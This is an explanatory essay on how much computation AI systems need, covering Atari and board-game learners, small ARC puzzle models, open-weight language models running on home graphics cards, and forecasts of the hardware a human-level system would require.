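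The interquartile mean has a similar weakness because it ignores the lowest quarter of scores, so BTR's 740 per cent leaves out most of its failures. BTR scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, 1 in *Venture* and 100 in *Private Eye*, and it also scored below the tester in *Pitfall*, *Skiing*, *Solaris*, *Hero* and *Bowling*. Several of these games give almost no reward until the player has done a great deal correctly, and BTR has no special method for exploring.

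The two-hour benchmark also leaves out most of the games that are hard to explore. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that such a tight limit encourages researchers to focus on easier games. Schwarzer and colleagues tested whether BBF had been tuned too closely to the benchmark's 26 games by running it on 29 others. The new games were much harder for BBF, but in both groups it roughly matched DQN, which had 500 times as much experience. BBF's design therefore seems to work beyond the games used to develop it, although two hours is still too little for many of the new ones.

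### Board games: KataGo and Hex

Go takes far more computation to learn than an Atari game, even after large gains in efficiency. David Wu's KataGo, published in 2019, learns by playing itself, as AlphaZero does. Wu reported that it needed 50 times less computation than similar programs. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards, while ELF had used thousands for two weeks. One such card would have needed about a year and a half to do the same training as KataGo's.

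KataGo needed less computing power partly because of general improvements to the method and partly because it used knowledge of Go. For example, it learns to predict which player will own each point of the board, and Wu gave the network information about which stones a common capturing sequence would take. Relying on Go knowledge makes KataGo less general than AlphaZero.

Playing takes much less computation than training. A pass through one of KataGo's larger networks, with 40 blocks of layers, takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so a processor core that manages 10¹¹ FLOP a second could choose a move without search in about a third of a second. Researchers who looked for weaknesses in KataGo in 2022 judged that without search it plays at about the level of Europe's top 100 players. They also trained an opponent that beat KataGo even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. The opponent's strategy,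 which amateurs could copy, exploited a weakness that KataGo's rating did not reflect and that a human professional would not have.

Experiments with the board game Hex show more exactly how the computing needed for training grows. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Each network trained on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card from 2018, and all the training took about 500 GPU-hours in total. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play. The fastest network on the 9 × 9 board came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in about three hours.

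Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's fitted formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the 9 × 9 board, or about four minutes on an RTX 4090 at its peak rate. Extending the formula to a 14 × 14 board gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or six weeks on the same card. Training for a 19 × 19 board would take well over a thousand years. Jones tested no board larger than 9 × 9, but found that results from small boards predicted those from larger ones well. The formula describes this family of networks, and other methods might need less compute.

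Jones also measured how far training can replace computation during play, by varying the number of positions that a trained network examined before each move. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the computation per move. This tradeoff ends when the program examines only one position per move, because no search remains to be cut.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives about 4.1 × 10⁶ FLOP per position for one of Jones's smaller networks. A program using this network, trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and examining about 360 positions a move, would use about 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per move. By Jones's trade-off between training and play, a program trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP would need only 10⁸ FLOP per move to play as well. The second program would use less computation in total after about 6.4 million moves, so the first would be better for someone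 playing occasional games at home and the second for a website with many players.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, and was surprised that the two were so close to interchangeable. A search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar link between training compute and strength in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Nobody has shown that the exchange rate of 10 to 15 holds outside Hex.

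### Small networks for ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver has to make the same change to a new grid.

In 2025 two very small models did unexpectedly well on the test. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, scored 40.3 per cent on the first version, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). It uses two networks that update at different rates, an arrangement inspired by the brain. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced them with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. This Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 per cent on the first version and 8 per cent on the harder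 second version, ARC-AGI-2. At four bytes per parameter it takes up 28 MB, which would fit in the memory of Carlini's 1995 Pentium Pro.

The small model gets its ability from repetition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how it starts with a rough answer and a set of working numbers, updates the numbers several times using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses them to revise the answer. It can repeat this for up to 16 rounds. The same two layers do every step, so the model uses much more computation than its size suggests. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites later analyses suggesting that the earlier model's success also came largely from repetition rather than its brain-like hierarchy.

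Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that the model beat most language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01 per cent of their parameters. The leading language models have since passed it by a wide margin. The comparison was also uneven, because the small model solves only ARC puzzles and is trained closely on them. It learns from the test puzzles' worked examples, along with thousands of rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, and it learns a separate label for each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines this use of labels, which it calls "identity conditioning". A new puzzle has no label until the model has trained on it, so the model can't solve it just by reading the examples, as a person would.

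Training also takes more computing power than the model's size suggests. According to the instructions published with the code, training for the first version of the test takes about three days on four H100s. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, so it might need more than two months.

The ARC Prize, an annual contest that uses these puzzles, gives every entry the same hardware. In 2025 each program had 12 hours on four L4 cards, without internet access, to attempt 240 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an average of three minutes each. The four cards together have about one and a half times the peak speed of an RTX 4090, so a full run can use at most 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24 per cent of the puzzles. Its program combined a 4-billion-parameter language model with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

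This limit covers only the final run. The teams could train beforehand on any machines they liked, and NVARC trained its language model on a large collection of artificial puzzles. The result therefore gives an upper bound on the computing power needed to attempt unfamiliar puzzles at that level, including some learning during the run, but it leaves out most of the training.

### Sixty networks or one

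The no-free-lunch theorems rule out an algorithm that does well on every conceivable problem, but one algorithm can learn most Atari games. BTR's designers built in some knowledge of what these games are like in general, without referring to any particular game. The program shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, gives the network four frames at a time so that it can detect movement, and counts every reward as at most one point.

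However, BTR trains a new network for each game. Training all 60 would take a desktop 29 days. Together, the networks would have about 175 million parameters and take up 0.7 GB, so a home computer could store them all and load the one for the game on the screen. To a spectator, this would look like a single program that plays 52 of the 60 games at least as well as the tester.

Someone who has played 60 games usually learns the next one faster, because many games share ideas such as dodging, aiming and collecting. BTR would start each new game from random play and need another 11.5 hours, even if it had already learned to aim in another shooting game. Clark and colleagues contrast this with language and image recognition, where researchers can adapt one large trained network to a new task with little extra computation.

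The figure of 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP is therefore for learning one game. Learning all 60 separately would take 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a single network that played all the games could need more or less than this. It might save computation by learning shared skills only once, or need extra computation to avoid losing what it learned from earlier games.

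## Language models that run on home computers

A language model handles many kinds of task with a single network, whereas BTR needs a new network for each Atari game. This makes language models the nearest thing to a general learner in everyday use. Several companies publish their models' parameters, and anyone whose computer has enough memory can run one of these open-weight models at home.

### Fitting a model into a card's memory

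Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. Qwen3.6-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, has about 27 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives the model's size as 55.6 GB, more than twice the memory of an RTX 4090.

Quantisation makes a model much smaller by storing its parameters less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the steps in a block are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.34 is stored as 3 steps, and the card later reads it as 0.3. The 4-bit version that Willison ran takes up 16.8 GB, or nearly 5 bits per parameter, because the scales need space and the method keeps some sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. The rounding usually lowers test scores only slightly, though the model can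 lose some of the facts it has memorised.

The card also needs room for a cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens, which saves recalculating them at every step. The research group Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, 7.1 GB for a cache covering 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for other software. By this estimate, the largest model that fits on an RTX 4090 has about 27 billion parameters:

27 × 10⁹ × 0.54 bytes + 7.1 GB + 2.1 GB ≈ 23.8 GB.

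The limit for an RTX 5090 is about 40 billion parameters. Models that reason at length need a bigger cache. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens take 16 GB, which would leave the RTX 4090 room for only about 11 billion parameters. Some newer designs need far less cache per token, and Willison's settings for Qwen3.6-27B allowed for 65,536 tokens.

Very small language models can run on very old computers. Gwern Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 project that runs a transformer with 25,000 parameters on a Commodore 64. Its parameters take up 25 KB at one byte each, which is far too small for a model to produce fluent language.

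### Tokens per second

To write one token, an ordinary model uses every parameter once, so the card has to read the whole model from memory. This sets a ceiling on its speed. For the 4-bit Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 4090, the ceiling is

1.0 × 10¹² bytes per second ÷ 1.68 × 10¹⁰ bytes per token ≈ 60 tokens per second.

An RTX 5090 could reach 107 tokens a second. At 60 tokens a second, the model performs about 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 4 per cent of the RTX 4090's peak rate and about a thirtieth of Byrnes's estimate for the brain.

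Real speeds are lower. AI Updates' *AI Model Roundup* (2026) gives about 18 tokens a second for this model on an RTX 3090, a 2020 card with nearly as much bandwidth. That is only a third of the calculated maximum, so either the software used the card inefficiently or the figure is unreliable. The same page describes the model as only twice the size of one with 8 billion parameters, which is a reason to doubt its figures.

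Mixture-of-experts models are faster because the computer reads only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. An RTX 4090 has enough memory bandwidth to run it at more than 500 tokens a second, but at such speeds other delays, such as starting each small calculation, take up much of the time.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads five or six tokens a second, so even 18 tokens a second is faster than most people read. But reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B, the previous version, generated 98 million tokens to complete the firm's Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks. Google's Gemma 4 31B generated 39 million and scored slightly lower. A home computer generating 60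 tokens a second, one answer at a time, would take 19 days to complete the tests with the Qwen model and seven and a half days with Gemma.

### The delay behind the best models

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long a model that fits on one consumer graphics card takes to match the best model anywhere. It counted open models of up to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 appeared. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to these models' best scores over time and another to the best scores of all models, then calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

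The delay was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broad exam) and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The longer delay on LM Arena is consistent with this, since LM Arena has no fixed questions. However, the small models were improving faster there, gaining 125 Elo points a year compared with 80 for the best models.

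Epoch AI left out models that only partly fit in the card's memory, although a user can keep the rest of such a model in the computer's main memory and accept a slower speed. Including these models would shorten the delay a little. Allowing for the long outputs of reasoning models would lengthen it, because the caches for those outputs leave less room for parameters.

That remains Epoch AI's latest measurement for consumer cards, but newer scores allow a rough update. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives 144.6 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of March 2025, and 144.9 to Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters released in February 2026. The delay is 11 months, though both scores are uncertain by several points.

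Artificial Analysis found a shorter delay. On its index, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting less than seven months after OpenAI released GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores about five points above Qwen 3.5 Flash, a gap of roughly four months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The estimated delay therefore still depends on the choice of tests as much as it did in 2025.

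By August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released that February, had scored 57. The smaller model was therefore still behind the best model of six months earlier, assuming the index had not changed much in between. When models of any size are counted, open models are closer to the best. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, but many of them have hundreds of billions of parameters and need several data-centre cards.

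### Capability per parameter

Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed the "densing law", which describes how quickly small models improve. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the number it actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The researchers found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months. At that rate, a model could shrink 16-fold each year without losing capability. They credit better network designs, training methods and data. The team develops small models itself, so it has an interest in the result.

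A November 2026 ranking supports the law's rate. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, K2 Horizon 7B scores 263 on a general scale and Gemma 4 31B, from April, scores 254. The newer model has less than a quarter of the parameters, which means a little over two doublings in under eight months. This is only one pair of models, and K2 Horizon 7B is among the strongest of its size.

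AIMultiple, a technology research firm, found much slower growth. Its measure divides benchmark scores by active parameters, training compute and price. It rose about 15-fold between 2023 and 2026, doubling every nine months, and grew by 105 per cent in 2026. The measure can't rise as fast as density, because even the most capable model can't score above 100 per cent on a benchmark. AIMultiple also switched to harder benchmarks in 2025. Its figure is therefore weak evidence against the Tsinghua rate, but it shows that the rate depends heavily on what researchers count.

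Some of the gain per parameter comes from using more computation for each answer. In the November ranking, Qwen3.8 27B scores 262 without written reasoning and 303 at its highest reasoning setting, with the same parameters. This helps users whose graphics cards have little memory, but the total FLOP per answer falls more slowly than the parameter count.

Memorised facts also limit how long the law can continue. Epoch AI's data list GPT-4, from June 2023, at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. If density doubled every three months, an equally capable model would need about 110 million parameters by December 2026. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could store only 27 MB of facts. It might match GPT-4 at some kinds of reasoning, but it could not store as many facts.

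### Scores that people have also set

Home-sized models already score above specialists on some written tests. The table gives Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's scores for such models from early 2026, along with the best score for a model of any size. The human figures for MMMU-Pro are estimates from an earlier version of the test, and the mathematics row compares the models' scores in a mock contest with people's results in the real one.

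| Test | People | Home-sized models, early 2026 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 65–70% for experts in the subject | 76–86% | 97% |
| Mock AIME (school mathematics contest) | about 27–40% for the median entrant | 70–84% | 100% |
| MMMU-Pro (university questions with pictures) | 73–85% for students of the subject | 73–75% | – |

Each expert on GPQA Diamond answered questions in one field, while the models answered questions in physics, chemistry and biology. However, the questions have been public since 2023, and some may be in the models' training data.

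Models from late 2026 are probably better than these. In Artificial Analysis' December ranking, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini tie for first place with 300 points, while Gemma 4 31B has 253. Both leaders are mixture-of-experts models; Inkling 2 Mini uses 5.4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. At 4 bits, it would fit on an RTX 4090. Qwen4 35B A3B fits more comfortably on an RTX 5090.

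Models that run on home computers fall furthest behind the best models on tasks that take many steps. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Epoch AI lists a final balance of $463 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, while the best model finished with $16,843. On a set of puzzles about unfamiliar games, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 20 per cent and the best model scored 95 per cent.

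### Are small models as good as their scores?

Critics object that small models do well on familiar benchmarks because they copy large ones. The usual method, distillation, trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Ordinary training gives the student only the word that comes next in a text. A teacher can also supply its probabilities for every possible next word, such as 90 per cent for "Canberra" and 6 per cent for "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", so each example carries more information. In another version, the student learns from the teacher's written reasoning.

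Epoch AI names distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's output, as one cause of the short delay. In its data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. A model of the same size that learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much larger Chinese model, scored 62 per cent four months later. Reinforcement learning may produce a similar gain without distillation. QwQ-32B scored 59 per cent in March 2025, and its developers credited reinforcement learning for most of the improvement.

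In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger model, which someone had to train first, usually in a data centre. The small model's own training compute leaves out that earlier training, so it is not a valid upper bound on the compute needed to create such a model from nothing. Its running compute is a valid upper bound on the compute needed to run a model that capable, because a home computer can run it without the larger model.

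The objection is strongest on rare facts. The benchmark AA-Omniscience adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and allows a model to decline. Artificial Analysis reports scores of −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with −10 for GPT-5, which both had matched in overall level. A model that answered every question and scored −42 would be right only 29 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June 2026. Among open models, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and factual accuracy. Even Claude Fable 5.1, which set the record for accuracy in September, answered only 67.2 per cent of the questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

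More reasoning doesn't close this gap, because a model can't deduce facts such as a person's birthplace. The gap is serious in a model that relies only on its training, but much less so in one that can look facts up.

The evidence on long tasks is mixed. The vending-machine result supports the objection, but Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of multi-step tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at its medium setting. On a difficult test of work in a computer terminal, Gemma 4 31B solved 36 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5 at its low setting solved 27 per cent. If these models were merely good at exams, they should have done worse than GPT-5 on such work. They have improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones, but the largest models have moved further ahead.

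### Fitting a model on a card and finishing its training

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, count at least 12 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and eight for running averages that steady the adjustments. At that rate, the 24 GB of an RTX 4090 would hold these values for a model of only 2 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results.

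Yuan and colleagues got round this by keeping everything in the computer's main memory and sending the model to the graphics card one layer at a time. While the card works on one layer, the computer sends it the next and retrieves the gradients from the previous one. The central processor then uses those gradients to adjust the parameters. Each layer has to process many tokens at once, or the card would spend most of its time waiting for the next layer. Without the overlap between calculation and transfer, training ran 31 per cent slower.

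With this method, Yuan and colleagues trained a model of 120 billion parameters on a single H200, a data-centre card, in a machine with 1.5 terabytes of main memory. They also tested an RTX 3090 in a workstation with 251 GB. The table combines their measured speeds with two amounts of training text. The smaller is 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule, and the larger is 400, which is typical of recent open models according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

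| Parameters | Main memory used | Tokens per second | Time at 20 tokens per parameter | Time at 400 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 25 GB | 1,792 | 1.1 years | 21 years |
| 7 billion | 57 GB | 768 | 5.8 years | 116 years |
| 14 billion | 104 GB | 341 | 26 years | 520 years |

MegaTrain therefore solves the memory problem but does little to reduce training time. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.6-27B was trained on as many, its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 more than 2,000 years. Once trained, the model can generate about 60 tokens per second on the same card.

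Yuan and colleagues designed the system for adapting models that have already been trained, which takes far less text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 276,500 mathematics problems and raised its accuracy from 33 to 89 per cent. If each problem and its answer take 250 tokens, the RTX 3090 could process them all in about a day. The gain probably overstates what the model learned. The dataset contains many rewordings of the same problems, and the researchers split it at random into training and test sets, so the training set probably included near copies of the test problems.

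### Learning language from scratch at home

A home computer can train a small language model from scratch, with modest results. In 2022 Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein trained a network like BERT, Google's 2018 language model, for one day on a single graphics card. It came within a few points of the original BERT on GLUE, a benchmark of short language tasks on which people score about 87. The network still had to train on labelled examples of each task, which a person would not need.

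Models that write text need longer training to become useful. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy recreated the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters, and trained it on 10 billion tokens. This requires about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 roughly a day at its peak rate. The trained model scored about 30 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage from four options. Guessing gives 25 per cent, and people score about 95.

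Language models are much easier to train on simpler text. TinyStories, published in 2023, is another case of distillation. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had OpenAI's models write millions of stories using words that a three- or four-year-old would understand, then trained small networks on them. Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories of the same kind after about a day of training on one graphics card, but they could write about little else.

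The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits how much text a model can train on. Its main track allows 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by the age of 13. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens are more than 200,000 times as much. In a standard test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, the 2023 winner, from the University of Oslo, picked the grammatical sentence about 85 per cent of the time. Individual people agree with the official answers 89 per cent of the time. Across the contest's tests, the winner also beat Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

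A child hears each sentence about once, but the winning network was trained on the same text hundreds of times. If a network with 100 million parameters makes 500 passes over 130 million tokens, training takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is five to six days' work for an RTX 4090 at its peak rate. A brain performs about a thousand times as much computation by age 13, by Byrnes's estimate, though only part of it goes into learning language. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes over their training text from 2025.

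BabyLM is good evidence that a home computer can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. It provides little evidence about a 13-year-old's other abilities, because the contest tests mainly grammar and short language tasks. Children also learn from seeing, touching and talking to people, so the word count leaves out much of their experience.

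## Forecasts of the hardware a general system will need

The figures for a general human-level system can only be forecasts, unlike those for chess. Some are for running such a system and others are for training it.

### Running a human-level system

Byrnes's forecast is one of the lowest, apart from Yudkowsky's guess of a 1995 home computer. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023), Byrnes gave a 75 per cent probability that one RTX 4090 is enough for a system at von Neumann's level, allowing three years of improvement after the method becomes widely known. He gave 85 per cent to a weaker claim, that a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 will run such a system at no less than a fifth of human speed. He lowered both figures slightly before publication because of Cannell's objections about memory, and still stood by the published figures in June 2024.

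The median forecast on Metaculus in early 2023 was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 of these cards. It seems to come from Aguirre's (2019) question *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*. The question assumes that by 2075 someone has copied a whole brain in software, passed a strong Turing test (in which judges try to tell a program from a person) or otherwise matched human intelligence. Aguirre wanted to collect estimates, and the question resolves only if somebody publishes a figure accurate to within a factor of five. Forecasters have therefore had no feedback on their answers, and Byrnes found only one commenter who gave a specific argument for such a high number.

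*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* instead considers which real machines could run a dangerous superhuman system. A Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer that did 160 million FLOP/s, is probably too small, partly because programmers have had that much power for decades without producing such a system. IBM's Watson, which did 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2011, is probably large enough. The author is almost certain only about the extremes, a Commodore 64 and a top-ten supercomputer, whose speeds differ by a factor of 2.4 trillion.

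Neither argument for the middle of this range is strong. Desktop computers could have matched Kasparov about ten years before anyone wrote a program that did, so decades without success on a Cray-1 prove little. In the case for Watson, the author mistakenly uses the peak speed of one chip, 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as the total speed at which Google trained its language model LaMDA for 57.7 days. Google used 1,024 of those chips. A machine of Watson's speed would have needed about 140 years to train LaMDA, not under a year as the author calculates.

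Christiano remarked that superhuman chess takes much less computing power than an insect's brain, but this forecast covers only one game. A honey bee has about a billion synapses. At one spike a second and one FLOP per spike, its brain would perform 10⁹ FLOP/s, while Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating at 68 million instructions a second. Christiano also thought it conceivable that a mind as clever as a crow, but designed for science, would outdo people at research. Nobody knows how to design such a mind, but a crow has roughly 2 billion neurons and a person has 86 billion, so scaling down Byrnes's figure for the human brain by neuron count gives about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 3 per cent of what an RTX 4090 can do.

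### Training one

Ajeya Cotra published the best-known forecast of training compute in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using 2020's algorithms. She made several estimates, called "anchors", each based on a different biological comparison.

Her lifetime anchor starts with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. As Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she then multiplies this by how much less efficient than a brain the computer would be. Her central value for that factor is 1,000, which gives 10²⁷ FLOP. Her evolution anchor counts the computation of all our ancestors' brains and comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

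Anchors based on how neural networks learn fall between these extremes. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page about the writer Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running the system and 10³³ FLOP for training it. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it seemed inconsistent with measurements of how much training larger networks need. Byrnes gives it more weight because he expects researchers to find a learning method closer to the brain's, for which those measurements would be a poor guide.

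Cannell estimates that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly for their memory. In a year, 1,000 RTX 4090s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 400 million times less than 10³³.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the training requirement from scaling laws rather than from the brain's computing power. These laws are formulas that predict how a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as training compute grows. If a judge would need a very long passage to tell the model's writing from a person's, the model can presumably do written tasks of that length. Extending the formula gives the training compute needed to reach that level.

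Recent data from Anthropic suggest that this method can overstate the requirement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Reinforcement learning made the later models more capable without making them better at predicting text.

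| Forecast | Standard | Running or training | Computation | On RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | superhuman chess | running | much less than an insect's brain | far less than one card |
| Byrnes, 2023 | von Neumann's level in science | running | at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | one card, with 75% probability |
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | running | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 120 cards |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | strong Turing test or equivalent | running | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3,600 cards |
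| Cannell, by 2023 | human-level | training | not stated | about 1,000 cards |
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | transformative AI | training | 10²⁷ FLOP | 380,000 years on one card |
| Cotra, neural networks | transformative AI | training | 10³³ FLOP | 380 billion years on one card |

The training forecasts differ so much mainly because they assume different amounts of experience. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 10³³ FLOP would take more than three billion years. Byrnes assumes a childhood of 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. The larger total therefore reflects 160 million times as much experience at 100 times the speed. Byrnes also assumes software that nobody has yet written, while Cotra's totals are for the algorithms of 2020, so some of the gap should close as algorithms improve.

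### How fast training is getting cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of that improvement. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C* and related it to training compute *F* by

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the gain from using more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To measure *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

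e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The factor is very sensitive to *k*. Meta's three families of models gave values of *k* from 0.12 to 0.20, which imply yearly gains ranging from none to 50-fold. According to the review of Cotra's forecast, the actual gain is about 200 per cent a year, or a factor of three.

Extrapolations have had a clearer starting point since December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. BackslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some models had used considerably less, and that much of the recent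 progress had come from better algorithms.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. So 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable round figure for a leading model of 2026, but it may be a few times too low for the very best.

### From a data centre to one card

An RTX 4090 would take about 38,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If training became six times cheaper every year, the same capability would need only one year on the card after

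log(38,000) / log(6) ≈ 5.9 years,

or around the end of 2032. Starting from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would add about seven months. Using an RTX 5090 instead would save less than two. The assumed rate of progress matters far more.

| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | Years until one card could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit for small training runs, 2012–2023 | 25 |
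| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2023 | 14 |
| 3-fold | review of Cotra's forecast | 10 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 3 |

The two lowest rates come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Earlier research had put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks, with at most 29 million parameters, and found that the main inventions of those years together made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to 76-fold.

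They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at increasing amounts of computation. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in their experiments. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage for early transformers and 3,360-fold for all the improvements together. This is a long extrapolation from very small networks, but it would explain most of the difference between the two totals.

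A year of training on a gaming card provides 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the 2023 budget. At the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues found, a budget five times smaller would reduce the advantage by a little under half. Someone training at home therefore gets much of the benefit of the inventions made before 2023.

The six-year extrapolation depends on later inventions, which companies have developed for training runs thousands of times larger. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, but say they have too little data to test this. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP but by only 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP.

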